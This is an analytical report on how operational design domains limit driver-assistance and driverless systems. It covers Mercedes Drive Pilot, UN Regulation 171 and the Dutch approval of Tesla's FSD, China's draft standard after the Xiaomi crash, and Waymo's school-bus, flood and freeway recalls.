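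In the United States, Nevada confirmed in January 2023 that Drive Pilot complied with state rules, according to Mercedes-Benz (2023). In June, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the state's first permit to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public. The permit limited Drive Pilot to highways in five areas and Interstate 15 towards Nevada, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph (California DMV, 2023). It excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Buyers had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it.

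Very few cars in the United States appear to have had Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers, covers 114 cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. Others may have had the system but not needed the update. For comparison, Mercedes sold about 6,500 S-Class sedans in one recent year, according to Consumer Reports, although it offered Drive Pilot in only two states.

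This is too little use to support a conclusion about safety. If all 114 drivers had the invented commute, they would drive about 260,000 miles a year with the system on. By the rule of three, a year without a crash would still be compatible with a true rate as high as one crash every 88,000 miles. US traffic causes roughly one death per 80 million miles, a distance these cars would need about 300 years to cover. A single crash would be equally weak evidence that the system is unsafe. German customers added more miles, but Mercedes does not appear to have published how many.

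The argument that Drive Pilot is safe therefore relies on its design and on tests before approval, rather than on its record with customers. The strict domain excludes many known hazards, including the crossing traffic at Williston and the darkness in both fatal BlueCruise crashes. No one has yet shown how reliably the car detects the limits of that domain, or how well drivers take over after watching a film for half an hour.

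### Why Mercedes withdrew it

In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that the updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. EVMagz expected the same for the updated EQS, the only other model with the system. Mercedes spokesperson Tobias Mueller said the company did not want a system that "customer-wise, doesn't have much benefits", as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mueller expected a more useful replacement in two or three years.

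Weak demand was a large part of why Mercedes paused Drive Pilot. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, few customers would pay several thousand euros extra for a system with so many restrictions, even with a top speed of 95 km/h. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes of supplier. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had also reassessed regulation in the US, where a manufacturer has to certify a Level 3 system state by state.

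Regulation only partly explains Drive Pilot's narrow operational design domain. German law already permitted 130 km/h when Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for 95 km/h, and the company expected to reach 130 km/h only by the end of the decade. In California, manufacturers have to identify their own operational design domain when they apply for a permit, so the limits in Drive Pilot's permit probably reflected what Mercedes-Benz was prepared to support.

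### Can a narrow domain grow?

A strict operational design domain can make it hard for the manufacturer to widen the domain later. If the system works only in slow daytime traffic, few people buy it, so the manufacturer has less customer data to justify a wider domain and less income to develop one.

Mercedes started with a small operational design domain and widened it step by step. Drive Pilot's speed limit in Germany rose by more than half, and the 2025 US update allowed its use in certain construction zones. Mercedes's notice does not explain how this fits with the California permit, which had excluded them. GM has similarly expanded the Super Cruise map.

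But GM had hundreds of thousands of customers paying for the expansion, and its drivers remained responsible for watching the road. Mercedes's system had to take over that responsibility from the first day. Mercedes could gather evidence from test drives and simulation without any customers, so the lack of income was a bigger obstacle than the lack of data. Poor sales also give a safety regulator little reason to relax the conditions. A stronger reason to relax a particular limit is evidence that the car can handle conditions beyond it, which BMW had to provide for driving in the dark.

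Mercedes is still working on Level 3. WardsAuto reports that the company plans a system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would mainly require adding duplicate steering, braking and power systems to its newer cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These regulations may eventually allow manufacturers to get approval for roads that Regulation 157 does not cover.

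For now, Mercedes is concentrating on Level 2, which comes under different rules. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that drivers in Germany will be able to drive hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026. The US version will follow in 2027 on approved highways at up to 85 mph, according to *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia). A companion system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, will also steer through city traffic, and *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) reports that selected Californian owners will get early access in December 2026.

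American customers will therefore be able to use the automation at more than twice Drive Pilot's maximum speed and on many more roads, but they will have to supervise it constantly. If the car fails to detect a stationary vehicle at 85 mph, the driver has to notice it, which the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia failed to do.

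## European and Chinese rules on where driver assistance may engage

Since 2024, a UN regulation that applies in Europe has set requirements for checking whether a Level 2 car is inside its operational design domain. China drafted a mandatory standard on the subject after a fatal crash in 2025. The United States has no binding federal rule that requires a Level 2 car to make this check.

The UN regulation allows Level 2 systems to operate beyond motorways. The manufacturer still chooses the domain but must describe it to an authority before selling the car. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for hands-free use, including in cities.

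### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2. A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell the system, as it does under Regulation 157 for Level 3.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, calls the limits of the domain "system boundaries". They are "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions" that the manufacturer sets, together with other conditions that affect how the system works. The car has duties at each stage of a drive:

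1. **Before engaging.** The system may start only if it has not detected that it is outside its boundaries. The driver must be in the seat and belted, the driver monitoring must work, and there must be no fault that affects safety.
2. **Approaching a boundary.** If the car recognises that a boundary is coming up, it has to tell the driver "with appropriate lead time".
3. **Crossing a boundary.** When the car detects this, it has to notify the driver immediately, switch to stand-by and withdraw its help in a way the driver can control.

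All of this depends on the car detecting its boundaries, and the regulation is less strict about detection. The car "shall aim to" detect them, a phrase UNECE uses for things a system may not always achieve. If the car cannot detect a boundary at all, the manufacturer must document this and satisfy the authority that the system is still safe. A carmaker could therefore rely on the driver to notice fog, but it would have to justify this before the first sale.

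The manufacturer must also declare what the system can do. The declaration covers the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle, on a straight road and in a bend, and how the system responds to roadworks, the end of a motorway, junctions and traffic lights. The authority then chooses tests based on these answers and checks whether the car performs as declared. For BlueCruise, Ford would have had to tell the authority about the 65 mph threshold for stationary vehicles, which its manual left out.

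The Delray Beach crash happened on a road that Tesla's manual excluded. Under the regulation, Tesla would have had to declare the road type as a boundary and explain whether the car could detect it. If the car detected that it was on the wrong type of road, Autosteer could not have engaged. But Tesla could instead have declared a wider domain and tried to convince the authority that the system was safe on such roads. The regulation narrows the gap between the stated and the enforced domain, but it doesn't set the size of either.

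Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver who looks away must get a warning within five seconds and a stronger one within three more. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within another ten seconds. The sequence can last 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres.

UNECE and BlueCruise have the same five-second limit, and in both a look at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds before it can count as paying attention. UNECE also requires a strategy for repeated short glances away, but does not specify how many are too many. Ford's software did not count such glances in the San Antonio crash.

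### Where drivers may let go of the wheel

The original text of Regulation 171 requires the driver's hands on the wheel on every type of road. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver after at most five seconds with hands off the wheel, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. UNECE left the paragraphs on hands-free driving empty, marked "Reserved", along with most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres, such as a lane change that the car starts on its own.

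Slides by Bocharov (2021) list the car industry's main requests as more operating environments, more dynamic control, system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-free driving.

Regulators opened motorways first. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), notes that authorities can already approve hands-free assistance for motorway conditions. According to RDW, BMW has approval for hands-free motorway driving combined with automated lane changes, and Ford has approval for BlueCruise on motorways. Regulation 171 defines a "highway" as a road with no pedestrians or cyclists and with separated traffic, the same features that Regulation 157 requires. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that adds a "highway-like road" and covers when a car may withhold its hands-on request there.

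A further set of amendments, the 02 series, would go beyond this. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted it as a draft, although Norway had reservations. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that more hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. This worry is reasonable, because if the car steers, changes lanes and makes turns by itself, the driver has little to do except watch, and people do that badly.

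### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving did not fit Regulation 171, even with these changes planned. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote in a letter to RDW that the system appeared to go beyond the forthcoming 02 series (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026).

Tesla therefore needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a member state provisionally approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules, if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. According to Traficom, the main departures from the rules are that drivers do not have to keep their hands on the wheel and that the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty. Tesla needed other exemptions because the rules are written for separate functions,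 while its software works as a single unit.

In November 2025, RDW said it had agreed with Tesla that the company would demonstrate compliance in February 2026. RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, initially only for the Netherlands.

In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, RDW describes more than 18 months of assessment. Its staff tested the system for over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. They carried out more than 1,000 test runs, used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with Full Self-Driving, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas without it.

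This is far more scrutiny than any US authority gives a Level 2 system before sale. But 1.8 million km is too short a distance to measure rare, severe crashes. The comparison may also favour Tesla, because people driving test cars are probably more attentive than ordinary customers. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had covered about 24 million km, or only about 600 km each, "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW did not define. At the US rate of roughly one death per 80 million miles, fewer than 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the absence of a fatal crash is weak evidence of safety.

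In its first explanation, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In June, it used the more cautious wording "at least as safe".

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed. RDW said it had independently reviewed Tesla's statistics, and it rejected claims that the company had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). A Reuters investigation later found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims, according to *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026).

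The main conditions RDW has described concern the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps failing these checks temporarily loses access to the system. Tesla must also report on safety every month instead of every year. RDW mentions no restriction to certain types of road in its explanations.

Because this domain is so wide, a rule against engaging outside it blocks very little. Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". Tesla took the same approach to the use of Autopilot off the highway in its 2023 US recall. RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so the US investigation of Full Self-Driving in fog and glare may not apply directly to European cars.

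### How other European countries responded

Other EU states could recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a vote by all 27. Finland waited at first. Traficom had a positive overall view of the system and noted that it often made safer decisions than a human driver, but raised several problems in June:

- **Taking back the steering.** A hands-free driver first has to reach for a wheel that may already be turning. This could be difficult if the car makes a sudden mistake or slides on ice.
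- **Overtaking.** Tesla's manual warns that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp bends, but the software can still overtake on winding two-way roads where its cameras may not see far enough.
- **Speeding.** The driver could set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%.

The speed setting conflicted most clearly with Regulation 171, which prohibits a default offset above the speed limit. Tesla argued that the car sometimes misreads the limit, and that strict compliance could disrupt traffic when everyone else is driving faster. Both can happen, but neither justifies a 50% margin, which allows 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking on a dry road, that increases the stopping distance from about 34 metres to 60. A 10% margin would increase it to 38 metres.

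Tesla eventually accepted the smaller margin. RDW approved the change in early November at the company's request, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and RDW confirmed that the new name would appear on the car's display and in the manual. Germany had offered to support EU approval in return for the new name and the 10% cap, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026).

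On 16 November, RDW approved a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). This probably matters most on German motorways without a speed limit. It does not restrict hands-free driving in towns, which ETSC had objected to in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

Finland recognised the provisional Dutch approval of Tesla's system on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). By 2 December, twelve EU states had accepted it, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Germany was not among them, although its transport minister had called for fast EU-wide approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026).

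The member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval requires at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports that the European Commission still expects technical changes first, and that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any other carmaker could then seek approval for a similar system.

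### The Xiaomi crash and China's draft standard

China's government tightened its approach after a crash on a type of road where the driver assistance was meant to be used. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its navigation-based driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the opposite side. The car hit a concrete barrier and burned, and three university students died.

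Xiaomi published an outline of the car's data three days later. The system warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow the car. One second later, the driver took over, braking and steering. The car crashed between two and four seconds after the warning. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h.

At 116 km/h, a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 115 metres to stop. The driver reacted quickly, but the warning probably came too late for braking alone to prevent the crash. The system had also warned the driver earlier about inattention and hands off the wheel, though the last of these warnings came more than seven minutes before the impact.

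A geofence limited to expressways would have allowed the system to engage here, as Ford's did in the Philadelphia work zone. To prevent this kind of crash, the car needs up-to-date information about roadworks, or sensors that recognise a closed lane from far enough away.

The Chinese government first addressed advertising and software updates. On 16 April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. According to a transcript seen by Reuters, it told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements. It also told them to stop testing and improving driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without official approval.

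Accurate advertising may reduce overreliance, but it does not improve a car's ability to recognise roadworks. In September 2025 the ministry went further and published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2. The draft covers systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route, as the Xiaomi did. It would allow them to engage only within their design conditions and require monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze. Manufacturers would have to pass track tests, road tests and a document review.

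The ministry invited comments until mid-November 2025 and proposed that the standard take effect on 1 January 2027. The draft had no legal force, and a final version could change the requirements and the date.

### What the United States does instead

| | Europe | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority tests and approves the system | Tests against a mandatory standard (2025 draft) | The manufacturer certifies its own cars |
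| Outside the domain | The system may not engage if it detects this | The system may not engage (2025 draft) | No binding rule |
| Driver monitoring | Hands and eyes | Hands and eyes (2025 draft) | No binding rule |
| Software updates | Relevant changes go to the authority first | Official approval (2025 instructions) | No prior approval |

In the United States, NHTSA can act once it finds a defect. This can take years. The Autopilot recall, for example, came more than seven years after the Williston crash.

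Europe also collects data that US investigators have lacked. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must report how far customers drive with the system on, how often it switches off because the car has crossed a boundary, and what share of the distance is driven with the set speed above the limit. Authorities can use these reports to calculate crash rates and find boundaries that drivers often cross. The regulation does not require manufacturers to publish the reports, so the public may learn no more than it does in the United States.

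### Delayed benefits and slower updates

Elon Musk warned that delaying approval in Europe "will cost lives", according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026). If the system prevents more crashes than it causes, delaying it would lead to more crashes. Traficom does not dispute the potential benefits but replies that they depend on drivers understanding the system and using it properly.

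The harm from a delay also depends on the number of cars. Traficom counted about 6,500 suitable Teslas in Finland, or 0.24% of the passenger cars in use. In a country with 200 road deaths a year, that share would correspond to about half a death a year. If the system prevented half of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in roughly one-eighth of a death. The total would be larger across Europe and would grow with the number of cars. But if the system made driving more dangerous, waiting would save lives. RDW and Traficom were responsible for finding out whether the system was more likely to prevent deaths or cause them.

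Carmakers can also object that prior approval slows improvements. RDW points out that in the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the authority checks them only afterwards. Regulation 171, by contrast, requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of every change to an approved type, so an urgent safety fix could reach European drivers later.

Regulation 171 reduces this problem by letting the authority record a minor change as a revision, without a new approval. RDW handled the lower speed margin within the existing approval after judging that it would not harm how the car drives. Prior review can also stop changes that make a system worse. In Europe, Tesla would probably have had to explain a change like its quieter "FSD Degraded" alert before drivers received it, whereas NHTSA was asking about it two years later.

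## Driverless taxis: Waymo and Tesla Robotaxi

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It operates in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

Waymo's declared operational design domain in California covers every type of road and almost all weather. But in November 2026 the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept driving into closed lanes. Tesla lets owners use its supervised system almost anywhere, but runs its own driverless taxis only in limited areas.

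### What replaces the driver's judgement

In a Level 2 car, the driver can deal with conditions that the engineers overlooked. If nobody at the company thought about flooded roads, the driver will probably still brake at the water. A taxi passenger in the back seat can't do that, and driverless taxis often travel empty. The operator must therefore either build software that can handle each condition or keep the cars away from it.

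Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, says that the company decides where and when its cars may drive, and can change those limits for some or all of them at any time. Waymo may exclude certain hours, road features or weather. Within the limits, the car adapts its driving, for example by slowing down as fog thickens. Waymo designed the car to respond to conditions outside the limits by reaching a "minimal risk condition", much like the stop at the end of Drive Pilot's minimal risk manoeuvre.

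A car can also request remote assistance, in which a person sends it information or advice while the car still does the driving.

Waymo says it completes "a thorough validation process" before starting driverless service in a new area. Paoletto describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo argues that its technology transfers well to new places, but the filing gives no threshold for passing validation, such as a number of miles or a maximum error rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what standard a new area must meet, as with GM's criteria for adding roads to the Super Cruise map.

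Waymo also adds road types separately from cities. Before November 2026 it used freeways in only five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### California's permits

A company that wants to run a driverless service in California must declare its domain to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) also requires the manufacturer to certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. The declared domain must then match the one the vehicle enforces, whereas Tesla's 2016 manual excluded roads on which Autopilot would still engage.

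Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, the manufacturer of a light vehicle must drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it can get a deployment permit (California DMV's *Order to Adopt*). It must drive at least 100,000 miles across all stages of testing before it can offer a driverless service (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)). That distance is enough to expose frequent errors but not rare ones. At the average US rate, human drivers would have about a one in 800 chance of a death over 100,000 miles.

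Covington adds that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Each modification adds requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Waymo can therefore restrict its service overnight but needs approval to go beyond its permit.

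The domains that companies declare vary widely. The table compares the original permit for Mercedes's Drive Pilot with a 2024 entry for Nuro, a developer of delivery vehicles, from a list by the California DMV, and with Waymo's filing of August 2026:

| | Drive Pilot | Nuro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Certain highways | Two counties near San Francisco | All types, including car parks and driveways |
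| Time | Daylight | Day and night | Day and night |
| Weather | No heavy rain or heavy fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog | All, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | 25–35 mph | All speed limits |

Waymo's permit covers a wide operational design domain within a fixed area. In November 2025 the DMV enlarged that area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that Waymo had given no timetable for serving the new parts. The permit therefore limits where Waymo may operate, and the company chooses how much of that area to serve.

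Under the new rules, the DMV can also narrow a domain by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and the weather in which its vehicles may operate when public safety requires it, according to CDLLife. Local emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless vehicles must not enter.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark. In an earlier version, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmark. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human figures came from police-reported crashes,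 corrected for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting.

The longer study divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for automated driving system) reports that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly. The reduction at intersections matters for the domain because Autopilot failed at intersections in Williston and Delray Beach. Waymo designed its cars for such roads and does not need to avoid them.

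*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks this by comparing the mix of crash types rather than the number of crashes per mile. If all crashes fall by 80% but intersection crashes fall by 95%, intersection crashes shrink to a quarter of their former share. The two methods give results in the same direction, and the second doesn't depend on an estimate of how far people drive.

Dividing the crashes by type makes each result less certain. Suppose the human benchmark predicts ten injury crashes of one type and Waymo has two, a reduction of 80%. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from 28% to 98%. With 100 predicted and 20 observed, it would be 69% to 88%. (Both intervals treat the benchmark as exact, which it isn't.)

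*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which partly answers the objection that Waymo only looks safer next to old cars.

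Other objections are harder to answer:

- Waymo researchers led the crash-rate studies. The duty to report crashes to NHTSA limits how much the company could leave out, but outsiders still depend on it for the mileage.
- Waymo can withdraw its cars in bad weather, while many people drive anyway. Unless the benchmark allows for this, Waymo's miles are easier.
- An average from past service does not transfer automatically to a wider domain. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeways, and a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence about snow.
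- Fatal crashes are too rare to compare. At the average US rate, one would expect about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles and 2.5 in the 200 million that Waymo had reached by February 2026.

On this evidence, Waymo's cars probably crash and injure people much less often than human drivers do where the cars have operated. But crash rates exclude dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, and most of the incidents behind Waymo's recent recalls were of that kind.

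### School buses and a wrong answer from remote assistance

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. The software could then wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus and move it out of the way. By 17 November Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that waiting for the bus took priority.

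The school district in Austin, Texas, also wanted to limit the domain. On 20 November it asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as reported in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The company declined. It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

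At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, during hours when the school district had wanted no driverless cars on the road. The car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account is preliminary and comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

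The car had behaved correctly until it received the advice. Remote assistance lets a company operate in situations that the software can't resolve alone, but it also reintroduces human error, and the remote agent may have a poorer view than a driver in the car would. A safer design would keep the car waiting whenever its sensors suggest an active school bus, whatever the agent answers. This would cause some needless delays behind parked buses.

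Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. But a fault in Waymo's software, unlike one driver's mistake, can affect the whole fleet.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The update therefore did not end the problem, but the count alone cannot show that it failed, because Waymo's service grew and the remedy period was longer.

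### Flooded roads: a domain that was too wide

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The sensors had detected the floodwater. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the car might slow for the water but not stop. The company had allowed its cars onto these roads when flooding was likely, although the software could not be relied on to respond correctly.

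Waymo narrowed the domain on the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which received this interim remedy at once because Waymo owns them. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

After the 2023 Autopilot recall, Tesla's drivers could still engage Autosteer on roads outside its stated domain. Waymo had no driver to make that decision, so it had to keep its cars away from floodwater. Its remedy depends on predicting where floods will occur. A burst water main on a dry day would not trigger a weather restriction, and a car that reached the water would be running the same software as before the remedy. Passengers also lose service during some storms when the roads turn out to be passable.

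### Closed freeway lanes: an edge the cars did not recognise

A freeway can be inside the domain in the afternoon and closed for roadworks that night. In 2026 Waymo's cars entered such closures repeatedly, even after an update intended to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks |
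| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents involving closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed another recall |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes for the first 13 entries. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In others it gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard and entered the closed lane to do so. These faults need different solutions, because better recognition of construction zones would not correct how the software weighs a closed lane against other hazards.

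The June update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. The company had kept its cars off freeways during the investigation and did so again in the autumn.

Waymo's cars then had 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, compared with the first 13 over a period of similar length (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The update clearly did not solve the problem, but the rate per freeway mile may have fallen because the fleet had grown. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles it drove in each period.

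Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The DMV cited both incidents when it restricted the company, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)).

The freeway ban came two days after the Burlingame incident. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed it by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit. By contrast, NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot took more than two years to produce a recall. California could act quickly because it had approved a specific domain and could remove part of it without first proving a defect. But it acted only after a series of similar incidents, most of which had happened months earlier.

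The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and is still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As an interim remedy, the vehicles are staying off freeways.

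Excluding all freeways is a broad restriction. Waymo could instead exclude only construction zones, as California did in Drive Pilot's original permit, but a car can obey that exclusion only if it knows where the zones are. Road authorities can supply the locations of planned closures, but the car has to rely on its sensors to detect cones that a crew has just put out, and the sensors were part of the problem. With a map, the car can reliably avoid all freeways. But the same trips now use streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, which usually have more crashes per mile. If Waymo's record on those streets is as good as the crash studies suggest, the ban probably makes workers safer while adding a modest risk for everyone else.

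### Tesla's driverless service

Owners choose where to use Full Self-Driving in their own cars, but Tesla decides where its Robotaxis operate. NHTSA estimates that the Robotaxi fleet, made up of Model Ys and Cybercabs, has about 1,000 vehicles.

Tesla built the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over even in an emergency. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs. It told NHTSA that it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

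On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, into Tesla's certification that the Cybercab met the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its judgment that certain standards do not apply to such a car. The audit concerns the vehicle's equipment and design, so even a valid certification would not establish that the Cybercab can handle every road and every kind of weather in Austin.

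The other open case is more closely related to the operational design domain. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies at certain times. It opened DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. This evidence is too limited to show how common the behaviour is or whether there is a defect.

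If the allegation is right, the car has to detect a limit that changes during the day, much as Waymo's cars have to detect a lane that closes at night. A driver supervising Full Self-Driving can notice children and slow down. For a Robotaxi, Tesla has to handle the changing limit in software or keep the cars out of school zones when the lower limit applies.

Tesla's two policies can be partly reconciled. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla argued that domain limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver determined where to use it. A Robotaxi has no driver, so by the same reasoning Tesla must decide where it operates. Driverless software must also be shown to be safe on its own, while supervised software must be shown to be safe only in combination with an attentive person.

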